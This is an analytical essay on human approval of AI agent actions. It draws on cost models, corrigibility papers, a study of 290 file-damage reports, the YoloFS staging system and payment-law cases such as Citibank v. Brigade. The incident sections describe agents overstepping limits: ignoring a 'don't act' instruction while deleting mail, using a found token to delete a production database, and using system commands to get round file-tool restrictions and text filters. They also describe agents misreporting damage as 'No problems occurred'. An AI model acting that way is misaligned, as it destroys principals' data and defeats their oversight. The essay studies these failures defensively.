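For the irreversible action, asking prevents $12 of losses on average and costs about $4.50, so asking is worthwhile. For the reversible action, asking prevents only 12 cents of losses. Even a perfect reviewer would not be worth asking, because she would save 20 cents per action and cost $2.

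The result for the reversible action depends heavily on somebody always noticing the mistake. If an unnoticed mistake costs the full $20,000, asking is the better choice once the chance of noticing falls below about 63 percent. An action that costs $200 to undo may therefore still need approval if people notice only half of the mistakes in time.

Asking about the irreversible action is no longer worthwhile once the reviewer's catch rate falls below about 22 percent. Someone who approves almost everything without reading it could easily fall below that rate. The firm would then do better to let the agent act at once, or to find a better reviewer, even though the action is irreversible.

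Dropping the action becomes the best choice when mistakes are more common. If one irreversible action in a hundred is a mistake, acting at once loses about $150 on average and asking loses about $35. At that rate, asking would be better than dropping the action only if the reviewer caught more than 77 percent of mistakes. If she catches 60 percent, asking is the best of the three choices only when the chance of a mistake is between about 0.04 and 0.57 percent.

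The rule assumes that a refused action is lost for good. If the manager can release the payment tomorrow, a wrong refusal costs much less than $50. The rule also assumes that she catches large and small mistakes equally often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly on decisions that matter little. If that is true of her, her average catch rate understates how often she catches the worst mistakes.

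### Rules that look only at the action

Common engineering advice sorts actions by the damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends explicit human approval for high-stakes actions such as financial transactions, external communications and file deletions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions outright, lets low-risk ones through, and sends the rest to a person. Developers classify each action by its reversibility and impact. These rules depend on L but not on s or f, so they send an action to a reviewer regardless of whether she could recognise a mistake.

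*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula with the same omission. In its simplest version, the firm should review every action if the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. Reviewed actions do no harm in this model, which amounts to a perfect catch rate. In the irreversible example, the expected harm is $20 and a review costs $2, so under this formula the firm would review everything even if the reviewer never caught a mistake.

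Unlike the approval rule, the fuller version accounts for the possibility that one unreviewed mistake can lead to others. If the expected harm is 80 percent of the review cost, a firm that looked at each action separately would review none. When errors spread, the best policy in the book's example is to review about 92 percent of actions. The book presents this as a conceptual model and does not estimate it from data.

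There is a good case for the simpler engineering rules. Developers can often work out beforehand whether a deletion is permanent, but they rarely know a reviewer's catch rate. A fixed rule also works when the agent's judgment is wrong, whereas an overconfident agent that decides for itself when to ask will fail to ask about some of the actions that most need review. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives the example of an AI system that is convinced its user loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it concludes that she is biased against admitting what she likes.

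Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that people should be able to redirect a system even if its code contains errors. According to *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of this work, obedience to a shutdown command might depend on one small verified module instead of the system's entire set of beliefs and goals. A modest version of this idea is software outside the agent that holds every permanent deletion until a person approves it.

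But if an agent must ask a person to approve every irreversible action, it can come to treat her approval as permission for actions it should drop. Approval can also become routine where she has nothing to add.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every step of a long task. It recommends setting approval points by risk, reversibility and sensitivity, then relaxing them as agents prove reliable. In the approval rule, a more reliable agent has a lower p. For the irreversible action above, asking is worthwhile until p falls below about one in 2,700. To be 95 percent confident that mistakes are that rare, the firm would need to see about 8,000 actions in a row without a mistake and be sure that it would have noticed any.

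### What the reviewer knows

In the original game, the person knows everything that matters. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) consider cases in which she and the AI agent each know something that the other does not. In their File Deletion Game, a person wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent has code that works on only one version, and only the agent knows which. Whichever version she has, there is an even chance that the code works on it.

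| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the agent always asks but cannot say which code it has, the reviewer does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, which gives an average of 1. If the agent never asks, the best average is 0.5. The agent does best by running the older code without asking and asking only about the newer code, which could crash the computer. The reviewer answers as before, and the average rises to 1.75. If the agent could also tell her which code it had, she could avoid both failures, and the average would be 2.

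The paper proves that asking gains nothing if the person knows nothing relevant that the agent doesn't know. It also proves that if the agent can tell the person everything it has observed, it loses nothing by leaving every decision to her. Surprisingly, when the person has better information, the agent should sometimes ask less often. The number of approval requests is therefore a poor measure of how well people are overseeing an agent.

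These results assume that both sides reason perfectly and want the same thing. Real agents overlook dates and misread instructions, so a manager who reads the same page as the agent may still catch a mistake. But she has to read the page, and she has no particular advantage if the mistake concerns something she doesn't understand.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which proposes a way to build software around AI agents, gives three reasons to involve a person: her authority, her judgment of the context, and her ability to clarify what she meant. When the warehouse's agent proposes to delete old records, the manager is likely to know things the agent doesn't, such as whether "customers" was supposed to include companies that only asked for a quote, and whether she is allowed to order the deletion or needs the owner's agreement. She may also have heard about a lawsuit that nobody has entered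 in the database.

The reviewer probably doesn't know whether deleting a customer also deletes the linked invoices, or whether last night's backup worked, so asking her would provide little information. Running a test on a copy of the database or asking whoever maintains the database would be more useful.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a case where a reviewer's ignorance of technical effects causes an accident. A warehouse robot is about to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, so the grab would probably bring the stack down, for an average payoff of −840. If the shelf were sound, the average payoff would be +430. The floor operator, who has no background in robotics, cannot see the sensor readings and believes there is a 30 percent chance of a hazard. On that belief,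 the grab's expected payoff is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she would approve it. Asking her would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing the outcome, so the robot goes ahead without asking and the stack probably falls.

If the operator understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would know to stop the grab when it asked. In Tong's model she can learn this over repeated rounds, or learn from the results of earlier grabs, but some of those grabs topple stacks. The interface is also unusually restrictive, because the robot can only act or ask. A real robot that detects a broken bracket should be able to stop on its own and report it. Still, the example shows why it is unwise to send every action to the reviewer with the same prompt. If the robot also asks about hundreds of sound shelves, she can no longer tell from a request that a shelf is broken.

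### A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary

Suppose the manager sees only this sentence from the agent: "Pay $8,000 to our regular packaging supplier for invoice 4417." She can tell whether she wants to pay that supplier and whether the amount looks right. If the account number belongs to a fraudster and the agent hasn't noticed, she can't tell from the summary either. Her catch rate may be high for mistakes about her wishes and close to zero for mistakes about the account, so a single average would be misleading.

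The agent's summary is still not enough, despite Garber and colleagues' result about an agent that can tell the reviewer everything, because the agent has to know which details matter. Here, the manager needs to see the account number on the invoice next to the one the firm has used before. A longer explanation from the agent would mostly repeat its belief that the invoice is genuine.

The agent's training can also make its summary misleading. Garber and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI systems could learn to present flawed work as good when trained on feedback from people who saw only part of what happened. In their own model, the agent and the person want the same thing, but giving the person more information can still make the result worse if she ignores what the agent's decision to ask implies. An agent that chose what to show her could therefore have an incentive to show her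 less. A firm can avoid leaving this choice to the agent by having separate software take the account number, the list of files or the draft message directly from the proposed tool call.

### Approval as a right

So far, approval has been a way to get information, but people may also have a right to be asked. Someone who is certain that his neighbour would lend him her ladder should still ask before taking it, because it is hers. Likewise, if a company requires a director's signature on payments above $10,000, an agent that makes such a payment without one acts without authorisation, even if the amount and supplier are correct.

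It is clearer to treat the right as a limit on what the agent may do, and to compare costs only among the actions that respect it. The approval rule could instead count every action without permission as a mistake, but then p would equal 1 whenever permission is missing, and the calculation would only repeat a judgment somebody has already made. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a design that puts limits of this kind before task reward. The agent has five separate objectives, including deference to people and success at its task, with weights that give strict priority to those ranked higher. Task reward comes last, so the agent cannot trade deference away for better results. The paper is about keeping AI systems under human control, not consent, but the same ordering would suit an agent that needs a director's signature.

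The economic argument can still help a firm decide how to obtain permission. In the example above, an approval that catches no mistakes costs about $4.50 per action in wrongly refused work, delay and attention, so the firm has a reason to ask for permission in a cheaper form where the right allows it. For example, a director can adopt a standing rule that authorises all payments to known suppliers up to a set amount. Similarly, the neighbour can tell the borrower to take the ladder whenever he likes.

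The argument also shows that a signature that authorizes an action may be worthless as a safety check. A company that requires its director to sign may believe she is also checking the account number, even though nobody has asked her to or shown her the old number. Someone else should check it if she doesn't.

The argument cannot establish who has a right to be asked, or how large a loss would justify acting without permission. The warehouse manager can authorise a payment from the firm's account, but she cannot consent on a customer's behalf to publishing their home address. Reviewing the public reply might let her prevent the disclosure if she spots the address. If she decides the address doesn't matter and approves the reply, the customer still hasn't agreed to the disclosure.

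Information also matters to consent, because people can only agree to what they understand. If the director signs for a payment she sees only as a reference number, the company will have her authorisation on record, but she has hardly agreed to send $12,000 to a new overseas account.

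## Deleted files and databases

A reviewer judging a proposed deletion needs to know which files will disappear and whether other copies exist, but programming agents usually show only the command. The same command can remove one temporary file or every file the user owns, depending on where it runs and which other programs it starts, so even an attentive reviewer may approve a disastrous deletion.

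*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. The title refers to "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"), programmers' name for a setting that lets an agent run every command without asking.

### What 290 reports reveal

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most of them (205) came from GitHub, where developers share code and file bug reports. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The researchers dropped duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. That left 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of how an attacker could cause harm, and 83 weaknesses that nobody had yet shown to be harmful. The figures on harm below cover the 207 reports in the first two groups.

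The researchers read 100 reports themselves to work out the categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290 reports. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed its output and refined the definitions as they went.

We can't tell from these reports how often agents destroy files, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The reports are also a skewed sample of the mistakes. People are more likely to write about losing a dissertation than about a file they got back in ten seconds, but losses that nobody noticed are mostly missing too. The reports are much better evidence of how the damage happens.

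Agents overwrote files in 44 percent of the cases, deleted them in 39 percent and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17 percent. Of the cases where the report made clear whether anyone could restore the earlier state, 40 percent were unrecoverable, 29 percent took substantial effort to repair and 31 percent were easy to repair. The true share of unrecoverable mistakes is probably lower, for the reason just given.

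Later correction also requires somebody to notice the harm, and the agent cannot be relied on to do so. In 68 percent of the cases where its reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In one report it announced "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. It acknowledged the harm and apologised in 21 percent and gave a false account of events in the remaining 11 percent. Users noticed at once in 83 percent of the cases where their reaction is known, but a collection of public reports is bound to overstate this figure.

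### Why filters and prompts miss the damage

Zhong and colleagues sorted the causes into failures of the AI model, of the software around it, and of the user's review. Many reports involve more than one.

In 76 reports the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user wanted archived or renamed. In 50 it did more than the user asked. One agent was told to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code. A user who saw a plain list of the affected files would catch many of these mistakes, because she knows what she asked for. She might not catch the 27 cases in which the agent misused a tool. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which is command-line shorthand for the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory instead.

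Agent products try to catch dangerous commands with filters that compare a command's text with a list of patterns. This fails because the text doesn't reliably show what the command will do. A filter that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, does not block a line of Python that deletes the same files, and a command on the approved list can start a script that does almost anything. Filters that missed a command's effect contributed to 52 reports. In another 77, agents got around restrictions on a product's own file tools by using ordinary system commands, which the restrictions did not cover.

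Stricter rules also block legitimate work, and people then switch them off. One user disabled delete protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

Problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent run without asking, which the paper attributes to approval fatigue after hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt did not show what would change. For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks OpenAI's programming agent Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex asks permission to run a long script full of error checks, and offers to stop asking about `sed -i`, the part that edits the file. A user who accepts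 that offer allows Codex to make any `sed -i` edit to any file without asking again.

In the approval rule, a person who sees only such prompts has a catch rate close to zero for hidden damage, and asking her more often won't raise it.

### An inbox and a lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave OpenClaw access to her email. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and manages mail, calendars and other accounts. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog, Yue quotes her instruction, which asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

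The agent started removing messages anyway. According to Willison's description of Yue's screenshots, one command was to trash every inbox message from before 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times. It continued until she ran to the computer and shut the program down.

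Yue says her inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and that her instruction to wait was lost in the process. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session outgrows the limit, the software replaces the earlier part with a shorter summary. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that she had given the instruction in the chat, while text in the agent's memory file would effectively have survived. Readers also told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but none of her messages consisted of that word alone.

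She had tried the same routine on a small test inbox for weeks, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that its success made her overconfident. The trial could show whether the agent made sensible suggestions, but the inbox was too small to trigger a fault that appears only when there is too much mail.

*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who told a conference that the agent had deleted the "entire inbox", while Windows Central puts the number of messages in the hundreds. The command in the screenshots moved messages to the trash. According to Google's *Gmail messages are missing*, users can restore trashed mail for 30 days unless they empty the trash sooner. For accounts that an organisation manages, Google's *Restore a user's permanently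 deleted email* adds 25 days in which an administrator can restore messages. Yue could therefore probably have restored most or all of the mail, though neither Willison nor the press accounts mention whether she did. The trash folder was her backup, and she would have lost that too if the agent had emptied it.

The best-known example of an agent destroying somebody's data was probably reversible, but it was still a serious failure of approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, concludes from it that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily enforced. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which the model ignored an instruction and 28 in which compaction had removed it. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but no model can follow one that has been removed from its context. Yue would have been safer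 if separate software had held every deletion until she approved it, or if the agent's access to her account had been limited to reading and labeling messages.

### A production database in nine seconds

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, 24 April 2026, its programming agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database the software depended on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

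The agent was doing a routine job in a test version of the system when it found that some login details did not match. It searched for other credentials and found a token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses. The agent used it to send a single request to delete a volume (roughly, a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

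According to Crane, Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they were deleted with it. He restored the latest copy he could use, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything more.

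Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April announcement that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the deletion had made the customer's backups "look unavailable", and that Railway also keeps separate copies at another site in case of a disaster such as a data centre failure. He doesn't say which copy Railway used.

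In the end, PocketOS lost little or no data, but recovering from the deletion still took a weekend of emergency work by Crane and by rental firms that had never dealt with the agent or with Railway. Until someone could tell Crane that the backups existed, he had to plan as if the last three months of data were gone.

Crane complains that all of Railway's tokens gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones were available, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and led customers towards more access than they needed. On either account, nobody at PocketOS knew that a token for web addresses could delete a database.

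As with Yue's inbox, a written rule was supposed to prevent this. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands, at least in the version-control system, unless the user explicitly requested them. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what led to the command. Still, a human reviewer could have made the same assumption, because the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. She might have refused anyway, since nobody had asked for a deletion. But she would have needed information from Railway about which services used the volume to know that deleting it would take down the live system.

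Crane wants companies like Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. Railway chose a delay instead. Customers who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletion requests sent directly by software took effect immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both and also delays the deletion of backups.

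The delay would have been enough here, because Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. Nobody would have had to recognise the mistake beforehand. Rental firms use the database all day, which helped bring the loss to light quickly. If the agent had deleted an archive that people open only on weekdays, a 48-hour window starting on Friday afternoon would have closed before anyone looked for it.

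### Deleting now and erasing later

Railway's new policy is an example of soft deletion, in which the system hides data and marks it as deleted but does not erase it until a set period has passed. In the dam example, the decision maker could keep her options open only by giving up a period's electricity. Soft deletion provides most of the benefits of deletion while the data can still be recovered. The warehouse firm can remove old customer records from its employees' screens today, receive the lawyer's list of open court cases next week, and erase the records next month.

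Soft deletion also reduces the need for approval, as long as people notice a missing record before the system permanently erases it. The firm should therefore base the retention period on how long people take to notice. Two days is reasonable for a database in constant use, but the period should be longer than a year for tax records that the accountant opens once a year.

Some data must be permanently erased. If a former customer asks the firm to erase her details, hiding them doesn't meet her request, and a firm that never erases anything will eventually run out of storage. The manager should still check the final erasures, but can do so once a month by comparing the list of records with the lawyer's list. The agent should not be able to skip the waiting period. The PocketOS agent did so by using a route that had none.

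Soft deletion doesn't help when an agent overwrites a file, the most common kind of damage in the reports, because the file is still there with the wrong contents. To recover the old contents, the firm needs backups or earlier versions. Railway's *Backups* lists daily copies that last 6 days, weekly copies that last 27 and monthly copies that last 89. If an agent corrupts a table and someone notices two weeks later, all the daily copies contain the damage. The best remaining copy may be up to a week older than the mistake, so restoring it loses that week's work and any good changes made since. Backups also need to be stored where the agent can't reach them with its own credentials or any it might find.

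Many programmers rely on Git, a system that records versions of a project's files. It works well for undoing edits to code, but Zhong and colleagues describe several gaps. Git does not track files outside the project, and 42 percent of the harmful cases involved such files. It also skips files that the user has set it to ignore, which are often the largest or most sensitive. And it keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete.

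### Staging every change

To fill these gaps, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent's commands and the disk. Suppose an agent builds a program that includes a component an attacker has tampered with. During the build, the component changes the user's settings and tries to read the private key she uses to log in to other computers. A normal approval prompt would show her only an ordinary build command.

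With YoloFS, the agent can run the command without asking. When the command changes an existing file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and changes the copy. When the command deletes a file, YoloFS records the deletion but leaves the original on the disk. This method, called staging, shows the agent the folder as if the changes were real, so its later commands work normally. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent has added, changed, renamed or deleted, and can commit the changes, discard them or leave them for later. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

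YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed. In the example, the agent can see that a build has altered the user's settings, go back to the previous snapshot and try again with a different component. Going back does not erase the record, so the user can still inspect the attack. If going back was a mistake, the agent can return to the later state.

The private key needs different treatment, because undoing changes to files does not undo a theft. YoloFS therefore lets the user set rules for reading and writing files or folders: allow everything, allow only reading, ask before writing, ask about everything, or deny everything. A rule for a folder covers its contents unless a more specific rule applies. When the component tries to read the key, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user which program is trying to read which file. She can apply her answer once or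 make it a standing rule. If she does not answer in time, YoloFS denies access. Zhong and colleagues call this progressive permission, since she doesn't have to anticipate every rule before the agent starts. This question is also much easier to answer than whether to run a build command.

To test whether agents would use the snapshots, the researchers designed 11 routine jobs with hidden damage. One involved a code-checking tool that also deleted source files, and another involved a packaging script that deleted the source code it had packaged. Claude Code without YoloFS let the damage happen in ten jobs and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS and no extra instruction to look for damage, it noticed and undid the damage in eight.

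In the other three jobs, the agent accepted the changes because they seemed to fit the task. For example, a script copied a website's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be a normal part of publishing the site. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them, but no users took part to test whether they would. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot in the summary. A real build can change thousands of files, which would make damage harder to find. Once a user commits a deletion, she can recover the original only from a backup.

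Another test measured how often each agent had to stop for the user on 112 simple tasks, such as copying or deleting one file.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Average stops per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| GitHub Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of times Claude Code stopped for approval, and the share of tasks completed stayed almost the same. Codex did equally well on both measures. It lets the agent edit a project's files freely and asks only when a command has to run outside its restricted area, but it does not stage the edits. A program approved every prompt in this test, so the results show how many prompts people would face, not how well they would answer them. The count also leaves out the review before committing, which takes time.

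### What staging cannot undo

Staging works as long as the changes stay on the user's own computer. Once an agent has sent a password to a stranger, restoring every file on the disk does not make it secret again. The owner can change the password to prevent further use, but the stranger keeps whatever he has already copied. Zhai and colleagues' scheme treats reading a file as leaving nothing to undo. This is misleading for a file of passwords, where permission to read may matter more than permission to delete.

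YoloFS would not have staged either deletion described above, because Yue's messages were on Google's servers and the PocketOS database was on Railway's. It might still have helped PocketOS by asking before the agent read the file with the token, but only if the file was outside the project folder or somebody had set a rule for it. Otherwise only Railway could have delayed the deletion, just as only Google could keep Yue's messages in the trash for a month.

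## A mistaken bank transfer and payments by AI agents

Once money reaches somebody else's account, the payer can't take it back alone, and its return depends on the recipient, the banks and sometimes a judge. In August 2020, Citibank accidentally sent about $894 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, after three people had approved the transaction. No AI agent was involved, but the case shows in unusual detail how prior approval and later correction can both fail. The facts come from the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's decision in *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022).

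### An interest payment of $7.8 million

In 2016, Revlon took out a seven-year loan of $1.8 billion. Citibank administered the loan, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, five lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for shares of a newer one, and for convenience Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest they had earned so far, which came to $7.8 million. Nobody meant to repay the principal. Revlon still owed roughly $894 million of it, due in three years.

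The easiest way to do this in Citibank's loan software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan, then divert the principal to a "wash account" inside the bank. By default, the software sent every payment out by wire. According to Citibank's manual, staff could keep the principal in the bank only by entering the wash account in three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. The employee who set up the payment filled in only PRINCIPAL.

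Citibank's "six-eye" rule required three people to approve such transactions. A contractor's employee entered the payment, his manager checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval, writing, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." All three believed that filling in the PRINCIPAL field was enough.

The software then warned the checker that "funds will be sent out of the bank" and asked whether to continue, but it did not show the amount. He expected the interest to leave the bank, so a correct transfer would have produced the same warning, and he clicked "yes". Afterwards, the screen listed both $7.8 million and $894 million as paid. The employee who saved a copy assumed that the larger sum had gone to the wash account.

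### Three people with the same false belief

If two reviewers work independently and each catches 60 percent of mistakes, 16 percent get past both of them. But Citibank's two reviewers misunderstood the software in the same way as the employee whose work they were checking, so neither caught the mistake. Adding more reviewers with the same belief would not have helped.

The bank already had the information it needed to catch the error. Revlon's money for the interest had arrived at 4:54 p.m., before anyone entered the transaction. Comparing it with the total about to be sent would have shown a difference of about $894 million. The checker found the error the next morning by making much the same comparison, as part of his routine check of the previous day's credits and debits. Holding the payment overnight to make the comparison first would probably have done little harm, since the deal was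 due to close on either 11 or 12 August.

A firm could repeat Citibank's mistake by having one AI agent check another's payments. Two copies of the same model are likely to misread a confusing manual in the same way. A simple program that compares money coming in with money going out would be a better check on this kind of error, because its result does not depend on how anyone interprets the manual.

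### Two years of uncertainty

Citibank began asking for its money back at about 2:25 p.m. on 12 August, less than a day after sending it. Investment managers acting for about 200 lenders returned some $385 million, but ten others, acting for 126 lenders, kept about $500 million. They had a strong incentive to keep it, because investors believed Revlon was deeply insolvent and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. Their lenders could have sold the debt for only $100 million to $150 million.

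The same error was therefore easy to reverse with some recipients and very hard with others. Giving all wire transfers a single label would miss this difference.

Citibank began suing within a week. New York law usually requires people to return money they receive by mistake, unless they have relied on it so heavily that repaying it would be unjust. Under an exception called discharge for value, a creditor can keep a mistaken payment that settles a debt if the creditor did not mislead the payer and had no notice of the mistake. In 2021, the trial judge ruled that this exception applied because the lenders had received exactly what Revlon owed them and, he found, had no notice of the error.

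In September 2022, the appeals court overturned his ruling and sent the case back to him. It held that the exception did not apply because the loan was not yet due and because the lenders had enough warning signs that a careful person would have asked about the payment. For example, their contract entitled them to advance notice of any early repayment, and they had received none. Revlon had filed for bankruptcy three months earlier, while the court was still considering the case.

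None of the ten managers had called Citibank or Revlon to ask about the payment, although an administrator working with one of them had expressed surprise at it. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit said the lenders had no incentive to investigate because learning of the mistake would not have helped them. It reasoned that failing to ask is not careless "when knowledge of the true facts would change nothing", so it considered what a careful person would have done if ignorance could have cost him money. The information was worth about half a billion dollars to Citibank but had no economic value to the lenders, so a firm that pays the wrong person can't count on the recipient to report the mistake.

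The trial court kept a reversal possible by ordering the managers not to move the disputed money, and they agreed to extend the order until the trial. But in August 2020 nobody could say with confidence whether the payment was reversible, and two courts later gave opposite answers on almost the same facts. Someone deciding how carefully to check a payment like this should therefore treat it as irreversible. Citibank won its appeal, but by then it had been without the $500 million for more than two years.

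### How final a payment is

A payment is final when the payer's bank can no longer cancel it. A court can still order the recipient to return the money, but the payer then has to find the recipient and prove the case. The exception in the Citibank case comes from a 1991 ruling, *Banque Worms*, in which New York's highest court said that someone who receives money they are owed, without knowing it was sent by mistake, should be able to treat the transfer as final. The court cited Article 4A of the state's commercial code, which was meant to make wire transfers fast, certain and final. This certainty lets a seller ship goods as soon as the money arrives, but it also leaves the payer with most of the risk of a mistake.

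A cardholder can dispute a charge with the bank that issued her card if she never received the goods or never authorised the purchase. If the dispute succeeds, the bank takes the money back from the seller's side (a chargeback). With most cryptocurrencies, no bank stands between payer and recipient, so nobody can cancel a confirmed transfer.

| Payment | Who can reverse it | When the reversal window closes | Who usually bears the loss |
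|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The card issuer, through a chargeback | At the deadline for disputes, typically weeks or months later | The seller if the dispute succeeds, otherwise the buyer |
| Wire transfer | The recipient, voluntarily or by court order | For the payer's bank, when the transfer becomes final | The payer, unless the recipient returns the money |
| Cryptocurrency | In practice, only the recipient | When the network confirms the transfer | The payer |

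If the warehouse's agent has to pay a new supplier, the firm can make the payment easier to reverse by using a card instead of a wire transfer. This helps most if the goods never arrive. If the agent bought the wrong goods because it misunderstood the order, the firm may have no grounds for a chargeback, since the seller did nothing wrong.

### Time to make a telephone call

The United Kingdom has given banks more time to investigate some transfers before sending them. The government's main concern was authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending him money. Evans and Patel (2024) explain in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud* that, under the old rules, a bank could warn its customer but generally had to carry out a valid payment order.

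New regulations took effect on 30 October 2024. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), a bank can delay a payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer and needs more time to make enquiries. It must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order. It can then wait up to three more business days, but only as long as it needs to decide whether to send the money. Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) adds that the regulations cover how the bank should inform the payer, and make the bank liable to the payer in some circumstances.

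These requirements closely resemble the economists' three conditions for waiting. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* explains that the new information should come from the customer or relevant third parties, whom the bank can contact during the delay.

Requiring suspicion before a payment is delayed greatly reduces the total cost of delays. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments, of which ten are frauds that would cost £5,000 each, and that delaying a payment and making the calls costs £20. Delaying every payment would cost £2 million and prevent at most £50,000 of losses. If the bank's monitoring flags 200 payments as suspicious, including six of the frauds, delaying only those would cost £4,000. Even if the calls exposed only one of the six, they would prevent a £5,000 loss, which is more than the delays cost.

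A call from the bank to the customer may not help, because a victim who believes the fraudster will probably confirm the payment, much as Citibank's reviewers confirmed each other's mistake. The same problem arises if an AI agent accepts a forged invoice and the bank's query goes to the same agent. The firm using the agent should give the bank the number of a person who can check the account independently.

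The bank that receives the money may also know something useful, such as that the recipient opened the account last week. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, also consulted on how banks should delay incoming payments when they suspect fraud, according to its guidance *FG24/6* (2024).

The new power does not cover honest mistakes. If an agent misread an invoice, a bank could not use the power to delay the payment, nor would it have covered an error like Citibank's. It also cannot recover money already sent. The best measure of its usefulness would be how often banks refuse a payment after delaying it to make enquiries, and how often they delay a genuine one.

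### What a buyer signs

When an AI agent buys something, the seller and the bank also need to know whether its principal authorised the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, provides a way to prove that authorisation. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that in April 2026 Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards. One of the group's committees will develop it further, along with a contribution from Mastercard.

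AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two kinds of mandate, which are digital authorisations with a signature that reveals any tampering. The seller receives a checkout mandate, which specifies what the agent may buy. The companies handling the money receive a payment mandate, which specifies whom the agent may pay, how much, and from which card or account.

If the buyer is present, the agent searches for products and assembles a cart, which the seller signs as a commitment to fulfil the order. The buyer then views the final cart and signs both mandates on a trusted surface, AP2's term for a screen that ordinary software controls and no language model can alter. The payment mandate must state the payee, the exact amount and the payment method. If the agent later presents a different cart, the seller's check fails.

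A screen like this would have shown Citibank's checker the figure he needed, a payment of about $902 million, instead of a general warning that money would leave the bank.

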